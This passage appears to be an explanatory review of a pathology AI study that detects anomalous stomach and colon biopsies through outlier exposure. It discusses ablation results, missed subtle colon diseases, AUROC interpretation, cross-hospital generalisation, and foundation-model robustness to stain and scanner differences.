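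The full-set figures therefore differ slightly from the main results, at 91.49% instead of 91.01% for the colon and 94.40% instead of 95.04% for the stomach. Dippel and colleagues argue that large differences are still meaningful because the results varied little across the five parts. Differences below about one percentage point are best ignored.

| Stand-ins used in training | Colon, slide AUROC | Stomach, slide AUROC |
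|---|---|---|
| Everyday photographs | 52.17% | 75.21% |
| Public slides of seven cancer types | 82.73% | 88.80% |
| Charité kidney slides | 86.78% | 88.32% |
| Charité breast slides | 88.96% | 89.90% |
| Charité slides of mixed organs | 88.48% | 93.53% |
| Small intestine biopsies | 91.74% | 92.44% |
| Frequent findings of the other organ (stomach or colon) | 91.61% | 90.99% |
| Full set | 91.49% | 94.40% |

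The photographs came from ImageNet, a standard collection of 1,000 kinds of object. Hendrycks and colleagues showed that outlier exposure often works well with such easily collected images when the common data are also photographs. It failed on the biopsies because they were too easy to tell apart from photographs. The training loss fell rapidly after the first few steps, since almost any feature, such as the pink and purple stain, separates the two. Tumours have the same stain, so this difference does not help to find them. On individual patches, the AUROC was 50.72% for the colon and 55.91% for the stomach, close to guessing.

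The public cancer slides worked much better. They came from TCGA and showed cancers of the breast, bile duct, oesophagus, lung, pancreas, prostate and lining of the womb. Dippel and colleagues took up to 50 slides of each, 336 in total, and excluded stomach and colon cancers so that the detector would not train on the diseases it was meant to detect.

However, these slides came from other laboratories, which process slides differently from the Charité. A network can use the resulting differences in stain or sharpness as a shortcut, and may then learn less about the tissue itself. Most of the slides also show cancer, so they include few examples of other patterns.

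Dippel and colleagues obtained better results with mixed slides from their own hospital, the Charité, than with public cancer slides. The AUROC was 5.8 percentage points higher for the colon and 4.7 higher for the stomach. The Charité slides had been prepared in the same way as the slides of frequent findings. Part of the gain may come from having more slides, but the number of slides cannot explain everything, because the 204 breast slides worked better than the 459 kidney slides for both organs.

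### Why stand-ins need to be both similar and varied

Stand-ins that resemble common tissue force the network to draw a tighter boundary around it. Suppose a network could measure only the spacing of the glands in a patch, and that this spacing is between 4 and 6 in common tissue. If every stand-in has a spacing of 12, the network can separate them from common tissue with a boundary at 9. It would then count a diseased patch with a spacing of 8 as common. If the stand-ins had a spacing of 7 instead, the boundary would have to lie between 6 and 7, and the detector would flag the diseased patch.

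These stand-ins would still not help the network detect a tumour with a normal gland spacing of 5 but nuclei of size 12. The stand-ins had ordinary nuclei, so they did not teach the network to use nucleus size. It needs other stand-ins with unusually large nuclei to learn a boundary in that direction too. Real networks use far more than two properties, so a boundary may be missing in many more directions.

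*Diversified Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Informative Extrapolation* (2023) addresses the same problem in general image recognition. A limited auxiliary collection may not represent the whole boundary between familiar and unfamiliar data, so the method uses the available outliers to generate more varied ones during training. Other researchers have created similar stand-ins for photographs of subtle manufacturing defects by altering normal images until they look damaged. Dippel and colleagues did not need artificial examples because the hospital already had tissue similar to the stomach and colon, as well as very different tissue.

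For the colon, training on one type of similar tissue seems to have been enough. Training only on small intestine biopsies (91.74%) or only on frequent stomach findings (91.61%) worked as well as training on the full set (91.49%). Variety helped more for the stomach, where the full set reached 94.40%, compared with 92.44% for small intestine biopsies alone and 90.99% for frequent colon findings alone. The mixed Charité slides (93.53%) also did better there than either type of similar tissue.

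The difference between the organs may come from their anomalies. Of the 100 anomalous stomach slides, 60 show malignant tumours, including lymphomas, sarcomas and metastases from several organs. Only 31 of the 100 anomalous colon slides are malignant, and about half show inflammation. Varied stand-ins may help more to detect varied tumours, and similar tissue may help more to detect inflammation that changes the lining only slightly. The experiments do not test this explanation, since they give only one average for each organ.

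Comparisons with other methods may underestimate outlier exposure if they use only one kind of stand-in. Kahya and colleagues tested several methods, including outlier exposure, on other cancers, and used 516 slides of a single type of kidney cancer as the stand-ins. In the biopsy study, using only kidney slides instead of the full set of stand-ins lowered the AUROC by 4.7 percentage points for the colon and 6.1 for the stomach.

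### Does the detector need to see cancer in other organs?

Training on cancer from other organs does not seem necessary for good overall performance on the colon. The best evidence comes from the detector that used only frequent stomach findings as stand-ins. None of those findings is a cancer, so its training data contained no cancer of any organ. On whole slides, it still matched the detector that used the full set of stand-ins, and its patch AUROC was about the same, at 90.73% against 90.38%.

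But the overall AUROC could hide a drop in performance on cancers. Malignant tumours make up 31% of the anomalous colon slides, so a fall of 3 percentage points in their AUROC would lower the total by only about 0.9 points, and a small improvement on the other diseases could cancel that out. The ablation table does not give separate results for cancers, which would show whether this happened.

The evidence for the stomach is less clear. Adding slides from other organs to the frequent colon findings raised the AUROC from 90.99% to 94.40%. The added slides contained both diseased tissue and many kinds of healthy tissue, and either could explain the improvement. Using the public cancer slides gave an AUROC of only 88.80%, so exposure to cancer without similar tissue from the same hospital was not enough.

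The ablation experiments change the organs, the number of slides and sometimes the hospital at the same time, so they cannot isolate the effect of including cancerous slides. A direct test would compare a detector trained with only healthy auxiliary slides to one trained with both healthy and cancerous ones, keeping the organs and the number of slides the same.

### How many common slides are enough?

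Dippel and colleagues had about 1,000 slides of frequent findings for each organ. They also trained detectors on random samples of 1, 10 and 100 of these slides, with the same number of training steps. Performance rose with the number of slides but began to level off at around 100, and using all of the roughly 1,000 slides improved it only marginally.

A hundred slides may be enough partly because they yield about 310,000 patches of common tissue. Dippel and colleagues conclude that other laboratories could collect enough slides from routine work and adapt the method to other organs. However, this experiment varied only the number of common slides. A laboratory would also need suitable stand-ins, although the colon results suggest that a few hundred slides of similar tissue could be enough.

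A random sample of 100 slides can also miss the less common of the frequent findings. Autoimmune gastritis, for example, accounts for only 18 of the 961 stomach slides with frequent findings. A sample of 100 would contain about two of these on average, with roughly a one in seven chance of containing none. The detector might then flag autoimmune gastritis as an anomaly.

This problem would barely affect the AUROC. The 18 slides make up only 1.9% of the common slides, so if all of them scored above every anomalous slide, the AUROC would fall by at most about 1.9 percentage points. A laboratory that wants few false alarms would therefore do better to make sure its sample includes several slides of every frequent finding.

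### Loss function and network

The choice of loss function made little difference compared with the choice of stand-ins. Besides binary cross-entropy and hypersphere classification, Dippel and colleagues tested DeepSAD, a loss that pulls the vectors of common patches towards a centre and pushes those of stand-ins away. DeepSAD reached a slide AUROC of 91.66% for the colon and 94.60% for the stomach, compared with 91.49% and 94.40% for binary cross-entropy. With only one data split, these differences are too small to favour either loss.

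Binary cross-entropy was slightly better than DeepSAD and hypersphere classification at locating abnormal tissue. Its patch AUROC was 90.38% for the colon and 90.90% for the stomach, compared with 89.11% and 89.30% for DeepSAD. Hypersphere classification scored nearly the same as DeepSAD. The difference matters mainly for the heatmaps, which depend on the scores of individual patches.

Across all three losses, the slide AUROC varied by 0.2 percentage points for the colon and 1.2 for the stomach. Replacing the full set of stand-ins with the public cancer slides lowered it by 8.8 points for the colon and 5.6 for the stomach. The choice of network, like the choice of loss, mattered little. However, both networks that Dippel and colleagues compared scored single patches, so the comparison does not show how much a network that processed larger areas of tissue might improve the results.

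## Which diseases did it find, and which did it miss?

On average, the outlier exposure detector ranked cancers far above common biopsies in both the stomach and the colon. It gave low scores to four colon diseases that change the tissue only slightly: pseudomelanosis coli, intestinal spirochaetosis, collagenous colitis and lymphocytic colitis. Pseudomelanosis is harmless. Collagenous and lymphocytic colitis cause chronic diarrhoea. Doctors can treat both, but they need a biopsy to diagnose them.

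### How many slides tested the detector

The main results are based on 2,173 slides from the Charité, and only 200 of those are anomalous, 100 for each organ. The total of 5,423 cases in LMU's press release also includes 349 Munich slides and 2,901 auxiliary slides, which served only for training and mostly show organs such as the prostate and kidney. Allerton (2024), in *AI Versus GI Disease*, mistakenly describes all 5,423 as gastrointestinal biopsies.

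| Group of anomalies | Stomach slides | Colon slides | Diseases, both organs | Diseases with only one slide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malignant tumours | 60 | 31 | 24 | 11 |
| Other growths | 22 | 9 | 12 | 7 |
| Inflammation | 12 | 52 | 12 | 3 |
| Other | 6 | 8 | 7 | 2 |

The same heading can cover very different diseases in the stomach and colon. Eleven of the 12 inflammation slides from the stomach show ulcers, because the usual kinds of gastritis count as frequent findings. The colon's inflammation slides cover ten diseases, from severe ulcerative colitis to the barely visible changes of lymphocytic colitis. Eight of the nine other growths in the colon are high-grade adenomas, which can turn into cancer. The last group includes worm infections, pancreatic tissue growing in the stomach wall, and xanthomas, which are harmless clusters of fat-filled cells.

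Each organ has 100 anomalous slides, so each slide can add at most one percentage point to the AUROC. A slide adds the full point if it ranks above every common slide and half a point if it ranks above half of them. The AUROC therefore depends on which diseases the researchers collected. Because they added 74 archive slides, the mix differs from what a laboratory would see in a normal year.

### Overall results

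The main results are averages over the five cross-validation models. The table compares outlier exposure with the best method that did not use it, which relied on self-supervised learning (training without diagnostic labels).

| Method | Stomach, slides | Colon, slides | Stomach, patches | Colon, patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 95.04% | 91.01% | 91.37% | 90.47% |
| Best self-supervised method | 94.95% | 89.76% | 89.73% | 87.03% |

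The two methods are practically tied on stomach slides. They differ by 0.09 percentage points, and moving one anomalous slide from the bottom of the ranking to the top would add more than ten times that. On colon slides they differ by 1.25 points, slightly more than one such move would add.

Chance also affects the overall figures, because there were only 100 anomalous slides per organ. A standard formula puts the AUROC's margin of error at about 3 percentage points either way for the stomach and 4 for the colon. The margin on the difference between the two methods is probably smaller, since both scored the same slides, but a lead of about one point is still weak evidence that outlier exposure ranks colon slides better.

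The patch results show whether the detector found the right part of the slide. In *AI-based Anomaly Detection for Clinical-Grade Histopathological Diagnostics*, pathologists outlined the regions that define the diagnosis in one colour and other abnormal regions, such as inflamed tissue next to a tumour, in another. Because the tissue around a cancer can also be abnormal, it can be partly responsible for a cancer slide's high score. The detector would still flag the slide, and the heatmap would direct the pathologist to roughly the right area.

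Allerton calls the 95% and 91% "accuracy", which usually means the share of slides classified correctly. A detector that cleared every slide in the Charité cohort would find no disease, but its accuracy would be 90.8% because it would be right about all 1,973 common slides. Its AUROC would be 50%.

### Cancers scored higher than other diseases

For malignant tumours, Allerton reports 97.7% in the stomach and 96.9% in the colon, the best results by disease group that the news coverage mentions. The stomach figure means that a malignant slide ranked above 97.7% of the common stomach slides on average. The tumours varied widely. The 60 malignant stomach slides included 10 of signet-ring-cell carcinoma (whose cells often spread singly through the tissue), 7 of marginal zone lymphoma (a cancer of immune cells), and 4 of melanoma that had spread from elsewhere in the body.

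Even with an average this high, one of the 60 malignant stomach slides could have scored below every common slide. A biopsy with only a small area of tumour would be a likely candidate.

The cancer figures also give an estimate of how well the detector did on everything else. In the colon, the 31 malignant slides average 96.9%, which contributes 30.0 points to the AUROC of 91.0%. The other 69 slides contribute the remaining 61.0 points, so they average about 88%. The same calculation for the stomach gives an average of about 91% for the 40 slides without a malignant tumour.

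The detector ranked colon cancers almost as high as stomach cancers, and its lower overall result in the colon comes mainly from other diseases. The colon's AUROC is 9 percentage points short of perfect. Malignant slides account for only about 1 of those points, and inflammation, benign or precancerous growths and other conditions account for the rest.

One reason is probably that many cancers destroy the glands and fill the space with large, irregular nuclei, so nearly every patch of the tumour looks different from common tissue. Dippel and colleagues also report high detection rates for potentially cancerous findings in the colon, which they attribute partly to leaving low-grade adenomas out of the training data.

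Newer models have similar difficulties with early changes in other organs. Maier (2026), in *Nineteen Foundation Models and Barrett's Esophagus*, describes a test by Kazemi, Schüffler and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich. The test used 3,528 slides from 790 patients with Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that sometimes leads to cancer. The models could find cancer, but dysplasia, the abnormal growth that comes before it, was still hard to identify. Expert pathologists often disagree about dysplasia, so some of the apparent errors may reflect uncertain diagnoses.

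### The four diseases with low scores

How serious a missed slide is depends on the disease. In *Evaluating the pathological and clinical implications of errors*, Evans, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) reviewed the mistakes of IGUANA, an AI system designed to report normal colon biopsies automatically. They focused on abnormal biopsies that IGUANA had called normal, because those errors can do the most harm. The same question, how much harm a miss would do, applies to the four diseases that the Berlin detector scored low.

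**Pseudomelanosis coli** is a brown discolouration of the colon lining, usually after long use of laxatives such as senna. The glands look normal, but the tissue between them contains macrophages (scavenger cells) filled with brown granules. They take up the remains of dead cells from the surface of the lining (Medical University of Graz, 2016). Pathologists can usually recognise the pigment on the standard H&E stain. The condition needs no treatment, so a detector that misses it does the patient little harm.

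The detector's handling of colour may contribute to the low scores. Dippel and colleagues standardised the colours of every patch, varied them at random during training and turned about a fifth of the training patches grey. This helps the network ignore differences in staining, but it may also teach it to ignore brown pigment. For the colon, the slide AUROC was 91.49% when they trained with the random colour changes and 91.16% without them. Only three of the 100 anomalous colon slides show pseudomelanosis, so their scores could change with little effect on the overall AUROC.

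**Intestinal spirochaetosis** is an infection in which spiral bacteria attach to the surface of the colon. At low magnification they form a bluish band along the edge of the tissue, which can look similar to the normal brush border, a layer of tiny projections on the surface cells. The individual bacteria are visible at high magnification. According to *Treponema pallidum Immunohistochemistry is positive in human intestinal Spirochetosis*, pathologists first notice most cases on the H&E stain and usually confirm them with a silver stain, such as Warthin-Starry or Steiner. An antibody stain for the syphilis bacterium also reacts with these bacteria.

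The band is a few micrometres thick, so at half a micrometre per pixel it takes up only a few pixels at the edge of the tissue. The glands below it can look normal, and patches from deeper in the biopsy do not contain the band.

It is unclear how much harm a missed infection would do. *The Basophilic Fringe*, a case report, says the infection appears in about 1% of colon biopsies, which would mean about 100 cases a year in a laboratory that examines 10,000. Many people with the infection have no symptoms, while others have diarrhoea, abdominal pain or bleeding. Patients infected with *Brachyspira pilosicoli*, one of the two species responsible, are more likely to have diarrhoea, to have HIV or a weakened immune system, and to recover after taking the antibiotic metronidazole. *Intestinal Spirochetosis* describes three patients whose doctors managed the infection in different ways, and notes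 that the guidelines do not specify whom to treat, a choice the doctor can make if the pathologist reports the bacteria.

**Collagenous colitis** thickens a layer of collagen just below the surface of the colon. This layer is a few micrometres thick in a healthy colon, but the disease typically thickens it to more than 10 micrometres, or about 20 pixels in the study's images. Pathologists can often see the thickened band on the H&E stain. A trichrome stain, which gives collagen a different colour, makes the band easier to measure.

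**Lymphocytic colitis** increases the number of lymphocytes, a type of immune cell, among the surface cells of the colon. A healthy colon also has some there, so pathologists usually diagnose the disease when they count more than about 20 for every 100 surface cells. The H&E stain is often enough, but an antibody stain for T lymphocytes can help with borderline cases.

Collagenous and lymphocytic colitis are probably the most important of the four. Both typically cause long-lasting watery diarrhoea. The colon often looks normal through an endoscope, so doctors need biopsies to diagnose either disease. If the detector classed the slide as normal and no pathologist read it, the patient could go without an effective treatment, such as the steroid budesonide.

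The four diseases account for 14 of the 100 anomalous colon slides: 3 of pseudomelanosis, 3 of spirochaetosis and 4 each of collagenous and lymphocytic colitis. If these slides outranked only half of the common slides, as expected by chance, they would lower the AUROC by 7 percentage points; if they outranked three-quarters, they would lower it by 3.5. These subtle diseases could therefore explain much of the colon's 9-point shortfall. For Munich, Dippel and colleagues also report results without pseudomelanosis and collagenous colitis.

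### Fine details and the layout of the glands

The bacteria, pigment, collagen and lymphocytes that indicate disease all fit within a single patch, but outlier exposure may not teach the network to use them. For example, the network can tell the colon from the small intestine by the villi, the finger-like projections that line the small intestine, without counting lymphocytes or measuring a layer of collagen. These signs of disease may then have little effect on the score, although a pathologist who knows what to look for can find them.

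Changes in architecture, the layout of the tissue, are also difficult to detect because they may not be visible in a single patch. In a healthy colon, the crypts stand side by side like test tubes in a rack. Long-lasting inflammation can make them branch, shorten or become unevenly spaced. To see this, a pathologist looks at several crypts together and checks how far down they reach. A patch may show only parts of a few crypts, and each part can look normal.

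Combining the patch scores does not restore the missing information, because the slide score does not depend on the patches' positions. Randomly rearranging the patches would destroy the layout of the whole biopsy without changing the slide score.

Active ulcerative colitis and Crohn's disease often cause other changes that fit within a patch, such as ulcers, pus in the crypts and dense groups of immune cells. The detector should find these more easily than the distorted crypts that can remain after the inflammation has healed. Distorted crypts matter for diagnosis because they can show that inflammation is long-standing even when little of it is active.

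Dippel and colleagues planned to address the problem with multi-scale models, which combine views of the tissue at different magnifications. A wider view would help with distorted crypts and with leiomyomas, which can look like ordinary muscle in a single patch. A closer view is more useful for spirochaetosis, so a wider view alone would probably not help there.

*Deep learning-based quantitative histopathology of endoscopic biopsies in Crohn's disease* describes a system built for one known disease and trained on expert annotations. Like a pathologist, it combines information at several scales. It tended to overestimate the number of inflammatory cells in the tissue below the lining where experts had seen few or none, and it had trouble separating neighbouring low grades. Combining scales can therefore help to measure a known disease, but it does not guarantee that a model will detect slight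 changes, especially without labelled examples.

### Could old slides or artefacts raise the scores?

The 74 archive slides are a possible source of error because they can be up to about twenty years older than the common slides. Stains fade, and laboratories change their dyes and procedures. If the detector gives old slides high scores because of their age, it will appear better at finding disease than it is.

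The archive slides make up 37% of the anomalous slides, so the effect of their age could be considerable. If age caused each archive slide to outrank 10 percentage points more of the common slides, the average AUROC of the two organs would be 3.7 points too high.

Pathology models can pick up such technical differences. Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology*, a study whose authors include Dippel and Klauschen, warn that foundation models can learn features of laboratory procedures and scanners that are unrelated to biology. HealthCapital's *A benchmark for trustworthy clinical AI* reports that, in every model tested in the same research, the numerical descriptions of most patches revealed which hospital they came from. The research compared hospitals, not slides of different ages from the same hospital. It also tested foundation models,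 whereas the best biopsy detector was a small network trained from scratch. These results show that the risk is realistic, but not how large it was in the Charité cohort.

Standardising the colours and varying them during training should reduce the effect of fading. The Munich slides provide better evidence because the common and anomalous ones all date from 2020 to 2023, so age cannot explain the detector's AUROC of about 93% on the stomach slides there. It did less well on the colon slides. Scoring common biopsies from the same old archives would directly test the effect of age in the Charité cohort. If they scored higher than recent common biopsies, age would be part of the explanation.

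Dippel and colleagues did test a related problem, the effect of artefacts, which are flaws such as folds, tears or blurred areas that arise when technicians prepare or scan a slide. A detector might flag a cancer slide because of a fold and so appear to detect the cancer. Researchers call this a "Clever Hans" effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to people's body language.

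To check whether artefacts influenced the results, pathologists marked them on the anomalous slides. Patches with artefacts had an AUROC of 75.64% in the stomach and 80.89% in the colon, well below the figures for patches with real anomalies. Dippel and colleagues conclude that artefacts did not have a major influence.

The comparison supports that conclusion but does not fully establish it, because artefacts can still raise a slide's score. If artefacts are more common on anomalous slides, perhaps because many of those slides are older, they could have inflated the AUROC. If they are just as frequent on slides of common findings, their main effect is more false alarms. The pathologists marked artefacts only on the anomalous slides, so the two rates cannot be compared.

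Some of the marked patches may also contain diseased tissue. If a blurred patch of tumour gets a high score because of the tumour, the analysis overstates the effect of the blur. Recalculating the slide AUROC with the artefact patches removed from all slides would show more directly how much they affect it.

### Should the design detect any disease?

Four of the 22 uncommon colon diseases in the cohort got low scores. This contradicts Dippel and colleagues' argument that their method's design should let it find "any pathological alteration" in the long tail of gastrointestinal diagnoses, which includes all four diseases. The results give much better support to Müller's narrower claim, in the LMU press release, that the best model reliably detected "a broad range of rarer pathologies".

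The design does not justify the broader claim either, because outlier exposure does not guarantee a high score for a disease that leaves the tissue looking almost normal. The claim also refers to gastrointestinal biopsies in general, but the researchers built and tested detectors only for the stomach and colon, not the small intestine.

Even a good result for a particular disease often rests on very few slides. Suppose that a detector misses a share m of all slides with some disease. The probability that it flags all n slides in a test is then

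(1 − m)ⁿ

The cohort has only one hepatoid adenocarcinoma, so flagging it would be weak evidence of how often the detector finds this cancer. A detector that misses half of all such cases would still have a 50% chance of flagging that slide. With four slides, its chance of flagging all of them would fall to about 6%. Colorectal cancer is the largest group of anomalies, with 23 slides, but even flagging all 23 would be consistent with a miss rate of up to about 12%, since a detector with that miss rate would have about a 5% chance of doing so.

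Each disease with a single slide tests the detector on another unfamiliar kind of tissue, so high scores for many of the 23 would be good evidence that the method generalises, but little evidence about any one disease. That conclusion would apply best to diseases similar to those in the cohort. Eleven of the 23 are malignant tumours, the group on which the detector did best, and only three are inflammatory diseases.

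The cohort's list of diagnoses also omits several uncommon diseases that pathologists look for in these biopsies. In cytomegalovirus infection, which can be dangerous for patients with weak immune systems, a biopsy may contain only a few enlarged cells with the typical signs of the virus. Amyloidosis leaves deposits of abnormal protein that can look like ordinary pink tissue on the H&E stain, so pathologists confirm it with a Congo red stain. In mild graft-versus-host disease, a complication of bone marrow transplants, the main sign can be scattered dying cells in the crypts. All three can be as hard to spot as the four colon diseases that got low scores.

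## Does it work on slides from another hospital?

The Berlin detectors ranked stomach slides from Munich almost as well as those from Berlin, but did less well on colon slides. The Munich slides came from a different laboratory and a different type of scanner, and the researchers did not retrain the detectors for them. In his thesis, Dippel names differences in staining, scanners and institutional practices as one of the obstacles that have kept pathology AI out of routine diagnosis.

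### How a laboratory leaves its mark on a slide

Two laboratories can process the same tissue and produce images that look different. A thicker section takes up more dye and looks darker. Dyes vary between manufacturers, and laboratories leave sections in them for different lengths of time. Scanners differ in optics, resolution, compression and image-processing software. These differences give each laboratory's slides a distinctive look that is medically irrelevant but easy for a network to detect.

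In *Biased data, biased AI*, researchers tested 8,579 TCGA slides from more than 140 institutions. Using vectors from a network trained only on pictures of non-medical objects, they identified a slide's institution with 70% accuracy. With a network trained to classify cancers, the accuracy was over 86%. Some of this accuracy may reflect real biology, because each TCGA code for a source institution also stands for a single type of cancer (*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance*, 2026).

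The signature does the most harm when it coincides with the diagnosis in the training data. Kömen, Dippel and colleagues (2024) showed this with lymph nodes from two Dutch hospitals in *Do Histopathological Foundation Models Eliminate Batch Effects?*. They trained simple classifiers on the vectors of nine foundation models to tell breast cancer metastases from normal tissue. When both hospitals supplied equal numbers of tumour and normal patches, accuracy was above 90%. They also trained classifiers on tumour patches from one hospital and normal patches from the other, then tested them on the reverse arrangement. Accuracy fell below 50%, worse than guessing, because the classifiers had largely learned to recognise the hospital.

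The outlier exposure detector could not learn this shortcut, because its common slides and its stand-ins all came from the Charité in Berlin. But it also had no slides from other hospitals from which to learn that a different stain is harmless, so healthy tissue from Munich could get a high score just because it looked different from Berlin's.

### The Munich test

The LMU cohort has 192 stomach and 157 colon slides from routine diagnosis between 2020 and 2023. LMU scanned its slides with a Leica Aperio GT 450, whereas the Charité used a 3DHistech P1000. Dippel and colleagues prepared the patches as before, then scored every slide with all five cross-validation models and averaged the results.

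| | Stomach | Colon |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent findings | 164 slides | 63 slides |
| Malignant tumours | 24 slides | 30 slides |
| Other growths | 2 slides | 6 slides |
| Inflammation | 2 slides | 55 slides |
| Pseudomelanosis coli | none | 3 slides |
| Slide AUROC in Munich | 94.5% | 85.88% |
| Slide AUROC in Berlin | 95.04% | 91.01% |

The stomach result depends on only 28 anomalous slides, so each can change the AUROC by up to 3.6 percentage points. The standard formula gives a margin of error of about 6 points either way for both organs. The stomach figures are therefore consistent with no loss or a loss of several points. The 5-point fall for the colon could also be due to chance, although a real loss is plausible.

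The stomach test in Munich was easier than the one in Berlin because malignant tumours, which the detector finds most easily, made up 86% of the anomalous slides, compared with 60% in Berlin. If the detector had kept its Berlin averages of 97.7% for malignant tumours and about 91% for everything else, it would have had an AUROC of about 96.7% on the Munich mix. After adjusting for the mix of diseases, the drop in AUROC was therefore closer to 2 points than to half a point.

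The mix of anomalies does not explain the fall for the colon. Malignant tumours account for about a third of the anomalies in both cities. Pseudomelanosis and collagenous colitis make up 16% in Munich, and the four subtle diseases make up 14% in Berlin. The common colon slides differ more. Low-grade adenomas account for 56% of them in Munich (35 of 63) and 32% in Berlin, while normal tissue accounts for 17% in Munich and 50% in Berlin. The detector was not trained on low-grade adenomas. If it scores them even slightly higher than normal lining, their larger share would lower the Munich AUROC even if the laboratory and scanner had no effect.

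Dippel and colleagues left out slides with pronounced tears of a kind they had not encountered in Berlin. Such tears are part of what distinguishes the laboratory's slides, so removing them probably made the test easier. In routine use, the detector would have to score torn slides too, and a tear on a harmless biopsy could cause a false alarm.

They also graded the inflammation in the colon slides from 0 (none) to 3 (high) and matched the Munich slides to the levels in Berlin. A difference in AUROC between the hospitals is then less likely to come from differences in inflammation. But the matched slides may not represent the inflammation that Munich's pathologists normally see.

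Not every method worked on slides from the second hospital. The autoencoder's AUROC fell from only about 65% in Berlin to about 55% in Munich for both organs, which is close to chance.

The article concludes that the method generalises across hospitals and scanners. The stomach result supports this for one other hospital, also a large German university hospital. The laboratory, the scanner and the patients all changed at once, so the test cannot show which of them caused the drop in performance on colon slides. Rescanning the Berlin slides on the type of scanner used in Munich would isolate the scanner's effect.

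### Good ranking does not guarantee a usable threshold

The Munich AUROC compares Munich slides only with each other, so a signature that raised all their scores by the same amount would leave the AUROC unchanged. Suppose common slides in Berlin score 0.2, anomalous slides score 0.6, and the laboratory sets the threshold at 0.4. If the Munich stain adds 0.25 to every score, common slides score 0.45 and anomalous slides score 0.85. The AUROC is still 100%, but the detector flags every common slide. If the stain lowered every score by 0.25 instead, the detector would miss every anomalous slide.

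Such shifts occur in other pathology models. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* cites a controlled study in which researchers digitised the same slides on different scanners. The models' AUROC stayed largely stable, but their predicted probabilities shifted with the scanner. Dippel and colleagues report only AUROCs for Munich, so their results do not show whether a threshold chosen in Berlin would work there.

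### Altered copies helped most in Munich

Averaging the scores of ten altered copies of each patch made little difference in Berlin but helped more in Munich. Altering the colours of the training patches, rather than only their crops, also helped more in Munich. The table shows slide AUROCs from the same single split of the Berlin data as the other ablation experiments.

| Alterations | Stomach, Berlin | Stomach, Munich | Colon, Berlin | Colon, Munich |
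|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final settings, ten copies | 94.40% | 93.07% | 91.49% | 84.58% |
| Final settings, five copies | 94.47% | 92.49% | 91.54% | 84.77% |
| Final settings, no averaging | 94.66% | 87.59% | 91.09% | 82.24% |
| Weaker alterations | 95.02% | 91.42% | 91.55% | 85.60% |
| Crops only | 95.77% | 90.51% | 91.16% | 82.57% |

Averaging raised the Munich stomach result by 5.5 percentage points, and five copies gave most of that gain. Averaging probably helps because the network's scores are less stable for unfamiliar colours, so a small change in a patch can change its score a lot. If the copies' errors are independent, averaging n copies divides the typical error by √n. Five copies would reduce it to 45% of its original size and ten to 32%, so the second five would help much less than the first.

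Unstable patch scores inflate the slide score because it uses only the highest-scoring 10% of patches. If every patch on a harmless slide should score 0.2, but the scores have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, the top 10% will be patches with large upward errors, and their average will be about 0.38. Averaging over ten copies reduces the standard deviation to about 0.03 and the slide score to about 0.26. It cannot remove an error that all ten copies share, such as one caused by a stain that makes the whole slide look unusual.

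The training alterations had opposite effects on stomach slides in the two cities. Training with crops alone gave the best result in Berlin but the worst of the three training options in Munich. Adding the final colour changes lowered the result by 1.4 points in Berlin and raised it by 2.6 in Munich. A developer with only the Berlin slides would have had reason to leave the colour changes out.

Dippel and colleagues conclude that both colour alterations and stain normalisation are critical for use in other hospitals. Their experiments support the claim about colour alterations, at least for these slides, but do not test the claim about stain normalisation, because every detector in the comparison of training alterations used it. The final settings were also the best of those tested on the Munich stomach slides. If the researchers chose them after seeing those results, 94.5% is a slightly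 optimistic forecast for a third hospital.

### PathoROB and the robustness index

In *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology* (Nature Communications, June 2026), Kömen, de Jong and colleagues found hospital signatures in every model they tested. According to BIFOLD, their benchmark, PathoROB, contains about 100,000 patches from 34 medical centres, covering 28 biological classes such as tumour and normal tissue. The researchers could identify the hospital of origin from the vectors of 20 foundation models with 88–98% accuracy.

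In one example, an AI model confidently classified a clearly malignant patch as normal. The patch came from a hospital that the model had learned to associate with healthy tissue. This is the same kind of shortcut as in the lymph node experiment.

Being able to recover the hospital does not by itself make a model unsafe, since its vectors can contain the hospital and the diagnosis side by side. The *robustness index* measures which of the two has more influence on the distances between vectors. For each patch, the software finds the patches with the nearest vectors and counts two kinds of neighbour:

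RI = SO / (SO + OS)

SO is the number of neighbours from another hospital with the same biological class, and OS is the number from the same hospital with another class. Suppose a tumour patch from Berlin has ten neighbours: six tumour patches from Berlin, three tumour patches from Munich and one normal patch from Berlin. The six tumour patches from Berlin match in both class and hospital, so they do not count. The index is 3 / (3 + 1) = 0.75. The benchmark adds up the counts over all patches before dividing. A value of 1 means that all the counted neighbours share their patch's class but not its hospital, and a value below 0.5 means that most of them share its hospital but not its class.

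*PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that the 20 models scored between 0.463 and 0.877 in an earlier version of the study, and that models with more training data tended to be more robust. A low score has practical consequences. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen, 2025) describes an experiment with an older form of the index that classified cancers by their nearest neighbours and examined the errors. With Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest misleading neighbours came from the same hospital as the misclassified patch, compared with the 20% expected by chance.

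One weakness of the index is that it leaves out patches with neither kind of neighbour, as Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026) explain in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*. On the benchmark's lymph node slides, only 10–46% of the patches counted, depending on the model. Grisi and colleagues therefore measured, for every patch, whether the same tissue from another hospital was closer than different tissue from the same hospital. It was not closer for 9% of patches with the best of 20 models and 99% with the worst.

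### What the corrections achieved

The PathoROB team also tried to correct the models without retraining them. Besides stain normalisation, they used batch correction, which changes the vectors instead of the image. The simplest version subtracts each hospital's average vector from the vectors of its slides, which removes any shift they all share. This can also remove biological information, because if one hospital sends mostly tumours, its average vector partly describes tumours.

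BIFOLD reports that the corrections substantially reduced the risk of hospital-related errors but did not eliminate it. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* reports some loss of performance across hospitals even when stain normalisation and batch correction were used together.

Fine-tuning the foundation model itself has worked better on the index. In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026) raised the average index of ten models from 0.72 to 0.87. Phikon-v2's vectors for lymph node patches grouped by hospital before fine-tuning and by whether the patch contained cancer afterwards, even though the fine-tuning used no slides from those hospitals.

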